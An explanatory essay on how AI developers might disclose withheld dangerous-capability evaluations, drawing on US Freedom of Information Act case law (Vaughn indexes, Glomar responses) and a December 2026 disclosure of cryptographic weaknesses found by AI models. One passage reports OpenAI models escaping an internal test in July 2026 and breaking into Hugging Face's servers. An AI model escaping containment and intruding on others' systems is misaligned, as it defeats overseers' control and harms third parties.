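# Disclosing the existence and character of withheld AI safety evaluations

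## Why some AI capability tests are not published in full

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers run these tests before releasing a new model and describe some of them in model reports or system cards, but they seldom publish a whole test. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions about making pathogens, and usually the correct answers too. A withheld evaluation is one whose method, items or results a developer or government keeps wholly or partly from the public. Its owner can still disclose something about it, from the fact that the test took place to several pages of description.

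### The tests and what they decide

Much of the testing happens inside the companies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), describes in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. The outside evaluators include contractors and nonprofits such as METR, which tests how well models act on their own, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some subjects require government involvement from the start. Anthropic tests its Claude models for nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that it does so because the sensitivity of the information makes this testing hard for a private company to do alone.

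The tests come in a few common forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can reuse across models. In expert red-teaming, specialists manually try to get dangerous help from a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a human uplift study typically gives one group access to the AI and a control group other resources, then compares the groups' progress.

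Developers use the results to decide how, or whether, to release a model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, ask developers to test every model both without and with its safeguards. A model that lacks the dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even as a public download. If it lacks the ability but complies, the developer can perhaps release it, but needs better safeguards before the next, stronger model. A capable model that reliably refuses may be released through an interface the company controls, but not as a download. A capable model that complies should not be released until its safeguards improve. Real decisions are less simple because a test may not give a clear answer. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported uplift trials, red-teaming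 and benchmarks on biological weapons. After these tests, it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help for which its policy required stricter safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards.

### Existence, character and content

An outsider can learn three kinds of things about such a test. The first is its existence, meaning that someone ran it. The second is its character, which includes its type and purpose, how it bears on a decision, and why the rest is secret. The third is its content, meaning the items, methods and outputs.

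In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that it ran a biological uplift study on its new model in March. This discloses the study's existence, so readers know that the developer looked into this risk and what to ask about next. The developer adds that the study was a controlled trial with forty novices, that it ran with safeguards switched off, that the result led the company to restrict access, and that the tasks stay secret because they describe working laboratory steps. These details disclose the study's character, and readers can use them to judge whether the company's decision fits its own evidence. The study's content would be the tasks, the participants' answers and the grading key. An expert could use this material to judge whether the trial was any good, but a malicious reader could also use it to cause harm.

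Unless evaluators disclose that they have withheld some tests, readers can't tell whether the published tests are the full set or only those with flattering results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, calls this the "file-drawer" risk and asks evaluators to explain how they deal with it.

Disclosing that a test took place is of little use without a description of the test. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, its public account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing was a single sentence saying that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the safeguards were on or off during testing. It also doesn't show how hard the testers tried, which matters for a negative result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic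 risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on ability, because a model may fail at a task it would manage in a better test. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one kind in a cybersecurity benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

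### The reasons for withholding

Developers and governments give six main reasons for holding material back, which differ in how much they can justify withholding and for how long.

The most familiar reason for withholding a test is the risk of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. In a capability test, the hazard comes mostly from the content. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that detailed transcripts of a test may reveal hazardous information, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities from a model could be sensitive to share. The answer key to a virology test, for example,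 is just as useful to an attacker when the model fails as when it passes. A working protocol does not become safer with age, so it may have to stay secret permanently, but the developer could still disclose that the test exists and what it was for.

An attention hazard arises when a disclosure directs people to a harmful possibility they would have overlooked, even if the facts are already in print. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must search for the effective ones, so anyone who points to a promising area shortens the search. This can justify withholding some information about a test's character. A developer that says "We test for biological risks" reveals nothing new, since this is already in developers' published safety policies, but one that says "We delayed the release because of one obscure technique" might reveal a lot. The argument would extend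 to a test's existence only if the subject of the test were itself the secret. It is hard to say how long the hazard lasts. Bostrom observes that publication elsewhere weakens the case for silence but does not end it, because further discussion makes an idea more salient. A fixed review date seems the natural control, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes one for every restriction.

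Publication can also make a test less reliable. Developers train models on text gathered from the internet, so a benchmark posted online may end up in the training data, and the next model can then score well by recalling the answers. This is a good reason to withhold the test items, but not other information about the test, and it no longer applies once the testers retire the benchmark. They can then publish any items that are not hazardous in themselves.

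Security is a more urgent reason. A test may reveal a way to defeat the safeguards of a model already in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) that such a finding be shared only with those who need it to act. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the flaw or after a preset time, for which it suggests twelve months. Until then, it would also withhold the model's name, which is part of the character layer, if the flaw could add significantly to biological risk.

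Trade secrets cover content that cost money to produce, such as a custom benchmark or a technique for getting the best performance out of a model. They can stay commercially valuable for years, with no fixed end. A rival would probably gain little from learning only that a test took place, unless that reveals an unannounced model, and this exception no longer applies once the model launches.

State secrecy is the only reason that can lawfully cover all three layers, for as long as the classifying authority sees fit. Governments do not always use it fully. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, publicly directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and names the director of the National Security Agency as the official who decides which models cross the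 threshold. The order therefore discloses that the tests exist and some of their character, while the benchmarks stay secret. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers submit models for review before release. That framework is not classified, but the government has withheld it. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a US nonprofit seeking the text. The remark gives no reason for withholding the framework. The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted. The government later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to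 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

### When a commercial reason looks like a safety reason

A company can present a commercial reason as a safety reason without lying. Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property to another firm as a type of information hazard, so a developer that withholds a benchmark "because of information hazards" might mean only that the benchmark was expensive. The Frontier Model Forum lists misuse risks, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as reasons to keep details of training data private. California's redaction rule also lets AI developers withhold information to protect trade secrets or public safety. *Epistemic Norms* warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity" unless someone has to decide each case by a known procedure.

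None of these works documents a developer deliberately relabelling a commercial secret as a safety concern, and in many cases both motives are probably real. To help separate them, one can ask the developer to identify the passages that would help an attacker and to show them to a government tester with the right clearance. A developer worried about misuse should be able to do the first and have no safety objection to the second. A developer hiding a weak test or an awkward score will struggle with the first and may resist the second. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because outsiders need to check the claim and partly because there should be less danger to reveal. On that view, secrecy needs the most justification when a company publishes a reassuring conclusion but withholds all the evidence for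 it.

### What each audience loses

When test results are withheld, the public cannot use them to check a claim that a product is safe. This problem has grown in the United States during 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to the government's testing centre to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The public now depends more on what developers choose to report about themselves.

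When a company withholds a test, rival developers lose a warning. A new technique that draws dangerous help out of one company's model may well work on similar models, and their makers would want to test for it. Secrecy about government tests has a comparable effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Protect Democracy argues that the companies and evaluators now working on this type of failure cannot know whether the government's framework tests for it, or whether their own fixes duplicate or conflict with federal requirements.

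A developer can privately show regulators what it withholds from the public, but it can often choose whether to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which a company aims to share information with authorities when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and notes that the company has discretion over what it shares. Officials who know that a test exists can at least ask for it. If the developer also hides the test's existence, they may end up basing rules on the tests that happened to come out well.

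An insurer pricing liability cover for an AI developer, or for a hospital that builds on the developer's model, has few past claims to go on, so test results are some of the best evidence available. If the developer has seen a bad result and the insurer has not, the premium will be too low for that customer. Insurers who suspect this will charge everyone more, including developers with good results. If insurers knew the existence and character of a withheld evaluation, they could demand to see its content privately as a condition of cover.

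### The case against saying anything

One objection to describing withheld tests is that any description helps an attacker, and it has some force. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it, and a public statement that a model passed a weapons test is such a demonstration. Labelling something secret can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Given both points, someone could conclude that it is safest to leave these tests off public lists entirely.

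The argument against disclosure is much weaker for general descriptions than for specific ones. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme allows information to be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm, and the Forum's members also have commercial reasons to say little. Even so, the scheme's public tier includes the research question, the general scientific field, the broad method and the study's limitations, though some of this can be cut when a result is alarming. If these companies think they can safely publish most of a test's general description in biology, the most feared subject, then a blanket refusal to describe a test needs a reason specific to that test.

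It is still unclear how much a developer or government can say about a withheld evaluation before the description helps someone who would misuse it. Readers also need a reason to trust the description, because they have not seen the test, and a false or slanted summary would look much the same to them as an honest one.

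## How US courts make agencies describe the documents they withhold

US courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years. When someone challenges a federal agency's refusal to release a record, a judge must decide whether the refusal is lawful, even though the challenger has never seen the record. To make a fair argument possible, courts have the agency write a Vaughn index, an itemised list that describes each withheld record and justifies withholding it. Judges have rejected many of these lists, and their reasons show how a useful description of a withheld record differs from an empty one.

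### The Freedom of Information Act

Before Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, agencies could turn away anyone not directly concerned in a matter, as Vitell explains in *Toeing the Line in the Ninth Circuit* (1992). Under the Act, anyone may ask for a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, exempts properly classified information about defence and foreign policy, internal personnel rules, information that another statute protects, and trade secrets and confidential business information. It also exempts privileged internal advice, private personal files, law enforcement records whose release would do certain kinds of harm, reports on the supervision of banks, and geological data about wells. If the agency refuses a request, the requester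 can sue. The agency must then prove that an exemption applies, and the judge decides the matter afresh and can order the agency to release the records.

### Vaughn v. Rosen

The index is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who was studying the US Civil Service Commission. Vaughn asked for the Commission's reports evaluating how other federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, claiming the exemptions for internal personnel rules, internal memoranda and personal privacy. When Vaughn sued, the government's only evidence about the reports' contents was an affidavit, or sworn statement, from the director of the bureau that produced them. The affidavit was conclusory, meaning it gave the director's opinion that the reports were exempt but not the facts behind it. The trial judge accepted the affidavit and ruled for the government.

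Vaughn appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), Judge Wilkey explained why the affidavit left him almost helpless. In most lawsuits both sides have access to the facts and can correct each other, but here only the government had access. It said that the reports contained personal information, and Vaughn could not know whether this was true or whether the personal passages could be cut out. He could only argue that the exemption was narrow and that reports of this kind were unlikely to contain much personal information. A judge could read the reports in private, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody with an interest in their release would be there to point out the weak claims.

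Wilkey also thought the existing procedure encouraged agencies to claim that too much was exempt. An agency risked little by refusing a request, since the worst outcome was a court case in which the procedure favoured it. It gained little by releasing a record, which could make it look bad and would set a precedent for later requests. Because the court had to check the agency's claims, the agency might as well make them as broad as possible. A court with more material than it could check might see a few clearly exempt passages and conclude that everything was exempt. Wilkey described this as a tactic open to any agency and did not accuse the Commission of using it.

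The court required three changes. Agencies had to justify their refusals in detail, although they could leave out facts that would reveal the secret. They also had to divide long documents into parts and index them, so that a reader could match each part to the reason for withholding it. The Commission had claimed all three exemptions for its reports as a whole, and Wilkey called it "preposterous" to contend that all of the information was equally exempt under all of them. The third change, enabling requesters to test the government's claims better, would follow largely from the other two. The requester's lawyers could use the index to concede the good claims and challenge the rest, and the judge could rule on each item, with help from a court-appointed examiner if there were too many.

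Wilkey sent the case back to the trial judge and gave the Commission another chance to justify its refusal, without ordering it to release anything. He admitted that the new procedure might be a substantial burden, and hoped that agencies would lighten it by releasing more voluntarily and making secret material easy to separate from the rest.

### What goes into an index

A Vaughn index has no set template. Courts care more about whether an index works than about its form or length, according to *Vaughn Indices*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a US group that defends journalists' access to information. But the parts an index needs are fairly settled.

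An agency first identifies every record it has withheld in whole or in part, usually with a label for each. In *Founding Church of Scientology v. Bell* (1979), the D.C. Circuit added that the index must be one document, complete in itself. The Church of Scientology had asked the FBI for its files on the church, and the government argued that the court could find the reason for every deletion by reading five affidavits together. The judges tried this with some of the 354 documents and were frequently confused. For four of them, the FBI had first claimed the exemptions for classified information and internal personnel matters, then those for internal advice and personal privacy, and finally only the exemption for classified information. The only description of these four documents was in the earliest affidavit, beside claims the FBI might have dropped.

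The agency then describes each record in as much detail as it can without defeating the purpose of the exemption. In *Wiener v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1991), a case about the FBI's files on the musician John Lennon, the FBI withheld three documents under a statute that makes visa records confidential. Its index did little more than repeat the statute. Judge Browning found this insufficient because the FBI might have misunderstood what the statute covers. The FBI could have said that the records concerned a foreign citizen's request for a temporary waiver of visa requirements and included an official's recommendation. Sometimes an agency cannot say more. The FBI described another record only as tax return information, which Browning would normally have rejected too. But the parts of the record that were already public suggested whose tax return it was, so further detail would have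 exposed that person's affairs.

Besides describing the document, the agency must name the exemption it relies on and explain why it covers each withheld passage. The FBI did not do this in the Scientology case, where it made six deletions in one document and cited three exemptions without showing which applied to which deletion. The explanation must also cover every condition of the exemption. *Call the Lawyers* (2022), a set of training slides on these lawsuits by Stewart and Townsend, gives the example of internal advice. The agency must explain why the advice came before a decision, why it was part of the deliberation, and why it has not released any facts in the record. The agency must also explain what harm release would cause, a separate requirement that Congress added in 2016.

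The last part of the index covers segregability, the duty to release the parts of a record that the agency can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Stewart and Townsend advise agencies to state that they have released those parts and, if possible, to give examples. On the released pages, the agency must normally mark how much it has deleted and under which exemption.

This duty applies even to classified records. In the Scientology case, the FBI withheld three classified documents that listed agents engaged in electronic surveillance. The church accepted that the names were secret and asked for anything else in the documents that would not affect national security. The trial judge refused because the classification covered each document as a whole. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and told the FBI to look for passages it could safely release. It also rejected the trial judge's view that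 the FBI did not need to justify withholding about twenty-five internal memos because it had been generous with others.

### Good and bad descriptions

Jonathan Wiener, a historian who believed that the government had investigated Lennon to suppress political dissent, requested the Lennon files. A few of the documents contained CIA information, and Louis Dube, a CIA officer, discussed each of these separately in an affidavit. The table below arranges Browning's summary of one of Dube's entries under the parts of an index.

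| Part of the index | Entry for the document labelled CIA-3 |
|---|---|
| Record | One paragraph of CIA-3 |
| Description | It identifies the location of a CIA installation outside the United States |
| Exemption | Information that another statute protects |
| Link | The statute makes the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods |
| Harm | Disclosure would lead to public pressure in the host country to end its relationship with the CIA |
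| Segregability | The CIA claimed this exemption for one paragraph, not for the whole document |

Browning accepted this entry. Wiener did not learn which country it was, but he could tell what kind of fact the CIA was hiding and how the CIA thought releasing it would do damage. That was enough for him to decide whether the claim was worth contesting.

Dube's entry for another document, CIA-2, failed. The CIA had deleted three paragraphs from it, and Dube wrote only that their release could reasonably be expected to lead to the identification of a source, without giving any facts to support this. Wiener could not tell whether the paragraphs quoted the source, described a meeting that few people had attended, or did something else, so he had no way to argue that the CIA was wrong.

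The FBI's own descriptions were worse. It withheld several pages of document HQ-8 to protect personal privacy, and said only that the information related to a third party mentioned in its files. Browning read the document and wrote a better description, which said that a third party had told an FBI informant about several activists and the protests they were planning at the 1972 Republican convention. The document also discussed whether Lennon might organise concerts to pay for the protests, and described rivalries within activist groups. The FBI had withheld all of another document, NY-88, on the same ground. Browning's description of it included the activist leaders' personal hygiene and the odd behaviour of their pets. Lennon appeared only in the last paragraph, which said he was willing to play at a benefit concert if nobody announced it in advance.

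With these descriptions, Wiener could have argued that the FBI needed to remove only the names, or that the public had a strong interest in learning how widely the FBI had watched political activists. Browning also rebutted the argument that the FBI could say no more without invading someone's privacy, by publishing the descriptions in a court opinion without identifying the informant or the third party.

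### Indexes for large numbers of records

Describing every deletion separately works well when there are few documents. For larger cases, Stewart and Townsend recommend a coded index, in which the agency sorts the withheld information into categories, gives each category a code and an explanation, and writes the code beside each deletion on copies of the pages. One code might stand for the names of FBI agents and another for the names of people under investigation.

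The FBI's index of the Lennon files was of this type, and it shows that an agency can cite a code without giving a specific reason for a deletion. Beside many deletions the FBI had written "(b)(1) c3", which meant classified information from or about an intelligence source. Each time, the FBI gave the same explanation: the information might come from a private conversation, reflect a special vantage point, reveal the source's style of reporting, or be known to only a handful of people. The FBI did not specify which of these applied to which deletion. It had taken the explanation from a master response that it used for many requests, and the original index did not mention John Lennon. The FBI listed military retaliation against the United States among the harms that might follow from releasing information about foreign relations. Browning rejected the index because nobody could use it to challenge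 a particular deletion.

Vitell called Browning's standards "stringent" and argued that other courts should adopt them, but not all had by 1992. Coded indexes remained in use, and Stewart and Townsend were still recommending them thirty years later. A code causes no trouble when it covers something as uniform as agents' names, because the same reason for withholding usually applies to every name.

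A categorical index describes groups of records instead of individual ones. Agencies use it mostly for open investigations, where they sort records by function and explain how releasing each group would interfere with the case. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed reasoning by category for criminal records held by the FBI, on the ground that a person's privacy always outweighs the public interest in releasing them. The FBI tried to extend the argument to anyone named in its files. Browning refused, because the balance between privacy and public interest would depend on what each file said. So an agency can describe records as a group only when the same justification for secrecy applies to all of them.

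For very large collections, an agency may index only a sample if the court or the requester agrees. In a Glomar response, the agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists, so it provides no description.

### The foreseeable-harm test

For most of the Act's history, an agency could win a lawsuit by showing that a record fit an exemption, even if releasing it would do no harm. In 1993 Attorney General Janet Reno announced that the Justice Department would defend a refusal in court only if the agency reasonably foresaw harm, according to Pollack and Singh's *Foreseeable Harm* (2023). Congress wrote this test into the Act in 2016, partly because its members thought agencies were overusing the exemption for internal deliberations. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits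 disclosure. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Jason Leopold v. DOJ* that the test does not limit the exemption for information protected by other statutes.

The same court interpreted the test in detail in a case about an FBI agent who posed as an Associated Press journalist in 2007. The agent sent a link to an anonymous student who had threatened to bomb a school. When the student clicked on it, software revealed the computer's location. The press learned of this in 2014, and the Associated Press and the Reporters Committee asked for the FBI's records. The government withheld some of them to protect its internal deliberations.

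In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), Judge Millett held that an agency must explain how disclosure "would", not "could", impair its deliberations, and must connect that harm to the specific information it is withholding. The agency may give one explanation for a group of similar records, but each group needs its own. The FBI had offered two general paragraphs for all of its records, saying that staff would be less candid if they knew the public might read their opinions. Millett found that these paragraphs differed very little from an FBI declaration written in 2008, long before the new test existed. In an earlier case that the government won, the State Department had written several pages to justify deletions from four pages of records, explaining what part the deleted information played in a particular kind of decision and how its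 release would damage that work.

The government lost on three sets of records. A draft of an Inspector General's report on the tactic was the kind of document the exemption protects, but the Justice Department had used stock phrases to describe the harm from disclosure. The FBI's factual corrections to that draft were made on a simple form with no apparent room for opinion, so they contained no deliberation to protect. A set of draft slides merely explained existing policy. The FBI won on two sets of emails, in which its leaders discussed how to defend the tactic in public and its staff discussed whether to change it. The FBI's written explanation for the emails was as thin as the rest, but Millett found the harm obvious because officials were debating current undercover methods during a public controversy.

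This last ruling makes the test less strict than it looks, because a court may supply a reason the agency failed to give. An agency that loses under the test does not always have to release the records, either. The Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022) records that the case returned to the trial court, where the judge found the government's account of harm sufficient and ruled in its favour.

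### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could use most of this method for a withheld evaluation. If it withholds an entire biological test "for safety reasons", readers, like Wiener with "(b)(1) c3", can't tell whether the reason applies to the questions, the answer key, the score or the number of participants. The developer could give a separate reason for each part it withholds. It might withhold the questions because they contain working laboratory steps, withhold a technique for getting better answers from the model because it is a trade secret, and publish the test's date and purpose because neither reason applies to them. Three hundred questions could share one entry if the same reason covers them all. The score would need its own entry, because it may be safe to publish even if the questions are dangerous.

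Developers might not be able to describe their secrets as fully as Browning described the Lennon files. Those files were sensitive largely because of the people in them, so the court could leave out the names and describe the rest. Removing names would not make a dangerous laboratory technique safe to describe, and even a one-line summary might be enough to point an expert towards it. The tax record is a closer comparison, because the information already public made any further description unsafe. A developer in that position would have a good reason to write a very short entry, but only for the tests where this problem arises.

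The Act that gives the index its legal force applies only to agencies, which it defines as bodies of the federal executive branch, including government-controlled corporations and independent regulators. It therefore covers a federal centre that tests AI models but not a private developer. If a developer gives its results to a federal agency, someone can request them from the agency, but the developer may be able to rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

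A request under the Act also determines what the index has to cover. The agency must search for every record that fits the request, and a court can review how well it searched. In the case of the fake journalist, the FBI first told the Reporters Committee that it had no relevant records on the use of fake news links. After the news organisations sued, it located 267 pages. The D.C. Circuit then ruled that the FBI had not searched properly, partly because it had left out the Director's office. The FBI then released at least parts of another 328 pages, some of them in response to a later request. Nobody can make a similar request to an AI developer. The developer decides which tests to list, so a reader might not know that the most worrying test was missing, even if every entry was clear and well argued.

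A federal agency has to justify secrecy as an exception, but a private developer has no general duty to publish its tests, so it breaks no general rule by giving a poor reason for withholding them or no reason at all. The incentives that Wilkey saw in 1973 are therefore stronger for a developer than they were for the Civil Service Commission, which at least risked a court case. Even under the Act, much of the pressure on agencies comes from the threat of a judge. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that a requester has no right to an index while the agency is still processing the request, and normally gets one only by suing. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2* explains that officials then submit their statements under oath or penalty of perjury.

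Wiener eventually got the Lennon files because a judge could order the FBI to release them. In 2004, thirteen years after Browning rejected the index, a federal judge found that the FBI's evidence did not support keeping ten remaining documents classified and ordered their release, according to *Judge orders end to 22-year wait for John Lennon's FBI documents* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). An AI developer that publishes an entry as vague as the one for CIA-2 faces no such order and can decline when readers ask for a better description.

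## When admitting that something exists is itself harmful

An agency that files a Vaughn index admits that the listed records exist, and sometimes that admission gives away the secret. If a journalist asks the CIA for its file on a foreign official, a reply of "we have forty documents and will release none" could expose the official as a source. In such cases, US courts let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. The agency has to justify the refusal, and it loses the right to refuse once it has officially admitted the fact elsewhere.

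### The Glomar response

The refusal takes its name from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine under cover of deep-sea mining. When reporters found out, the CIA's director asked news organisations not to publish. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for its records of these approaches. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, and defended this reply with secret affidavits that the trial judge read in private.

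In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could give such an answer but objected to the procedure. Unlike Vaughn, who knew that the reports existed, Phillippi did not know whether there were any records and could not see the government's reasons. The court told the CIA to explain in public, in as much detail as it could, why it could not say whether it had records. Phillippi's lawyers could then test the explanation, and the judge should use secret evidence only where a public statement was not enough. The CIA later admitted that it had records and argued over which ones it could keep secret.

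An agency that gives a Glomar response must show that an exemption covers the existence or nonexistence of the records. It also has to give the same response when it has no records. If it said so every time it had none, refusing to answer would reveal that records exist.

A requester can defeat the response by showing that the government has already admitted the fact. Under *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the earlier disclosure must match the information requested, be at least as specific, and be official, so even an accurate leak to a newspaper doesn't count. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), a researcher had asked for records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician murdered in 1948, and the CIA refused to confirm or deny having any. But in 1948 its director had read from CIA dispatches about Gaitán at a congressional hearing. The D.C. Circuit held that the CIA had admitted to having those records,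 though it could still argue for keeping their contents secret.

### Answers between a refusal and a full index

In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit considered what an agency can say once a complete refusal is no longer credible. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked for records on targeted killings by drone. The CIA argued that confirming or denying that it had such records would reveal whether it was interested in drone strikes. By then President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser had publicly discussed the strikes, and the CIA's own director had commented on their precision. None of them had said that the CIA flew the drones, but Judge Garland ruled that this did not matter, because nobody could still believe that the CIA had no interest in drone strikes.

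Garland then discussed a "no number, no list" response, in which the agency admits that it has records but does not describe them or say how many there are. In 2004, an appeals court in Chicago had accepted this response to a law professor's request for CIA files about himself. Garland did not rule it out, but thought an agency would need unusual circumstances and a particularly persuasive affidavit. Other responses disclose a little more, and each has an equivalent for AI tests.

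| Response | What the agency admits | Equivalent for a withheld evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Glomar | Nothing | "We neither confirm nor deny testing for this" |
| No number, no list | It has records | "We have tested for this" |
| Count | How many | "We ran three tests" |
| Categories | What kinds, and why it withholds each kind | "Two question sets and one trial with novices, all containing laboratory steps" |
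| Full index | Each record | A separate entry for each test |

The ACLU gained little in practice. The CIA admitted that it had records, and in 2016 the same court let it keep the disputed ones secret. Admitting that something exists lets outsiders challenge the decision to withhold it, but the challenge may still fail.

### The mosaic argument

Agencies often refuse to give even a count or a date on the grounds that harmless pieces of information can be harmful when combined. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this "mosaic argument" in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about the names of researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The Court reasoned that a foreign intelligence service could learn something important from details that look trivial to anyone else. Similarly, someone might infer the subject of a withheld AI test if one public entry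 gave its date, another named the outside laboratory that ran it, and the laboratory's own website showed that it studies a single family of viruses.

This argument can justify hiding anything. Any fact might be the missing piece, and only the agency knows the other pieces, so nobody outside can show that the agency is wrong. The legal scholar David Pozen raised this objection in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). In one of the main cases, *Center for National Security Studies v. DOJ* (2003), the government refused to name hundreds of people it had detained after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that a full list would show terrorists where the investigation was heading. Two judges accepted this, while Judge Tatel dissented and criticised them for deferring to vague explanations. A later court, quoted in the Department of Justice's litigation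 guide, relied on this decision in saying that it is "unwise to undertake a searching judicial review" of predicted harm to national security.

A stricter rule would make the agency identify the other pieces of information, in private if necessary, and say what someone could learn by combining them. The agency could then withhold the piece that makes the inference possible and publish the rest. For an AI test, that might mean withholding the laboratory's name but publishing the date.

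### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, two AI developers and several governments had to decide how much to say about a discovery that affected much of the internet. Rumours that AI labs could break RSA, an encryption method that protects online banking, had been spreading since October, according to America 2.0's web page tracking them, *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). On 29 November, 21 cryptographers formed a group to advise on how to disclose such discoveries.

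On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In its notice, reproduced in part in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and described a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The developer Garrett wrote in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that readers took the NSA to mean anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine".

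Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that the discoveries were theirs. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do, so this was a dangerous-capability evaluation with a partly withheld result.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Each company found weaknesses separately, in recent months, while testing unreleased models | The models, the methods and the exact dates |
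| Affected systems | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the US post-quantum standards | The algorithms |
| Severity | The weaknesses are mathematical and are not an immediate threat to the public | How much easier an attack becomes |
| Response | They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and will move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 | Who has access |

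The companies had a strong reason to admit that the weaknesses exist. No single patch can fix a flaw in the mathematics, so thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption, and they need a reason to hurry. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so each month of silence would have exposed more messages.

### What outsiders worked out

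Within hours of the NSA's notice, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) had concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curves are the basis of another widely used family of encryption methods, and the most common ones, including P-256, use 256-bit keys. Valsorda inferred the weakness from the technical advice accompanying the notice. Its list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems covered elliptic curves other than two large ones, but did not include RSA. The NSA recommended RSA and a larger curve as temporary replacements. It also allowed a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against, presumably because this was the quickest to install.

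In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) read the same list "with less confidence". The NSA had recommended the larger curve and RSA for years, so Hurst would expect the advice to include them with or without a new attack. But more hints followed. The int08h blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collected several, including a report from security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had called P-256 broken. Google's Chrome team announced plans to stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027.

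Some hints conflicted. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the standard used in online finance.

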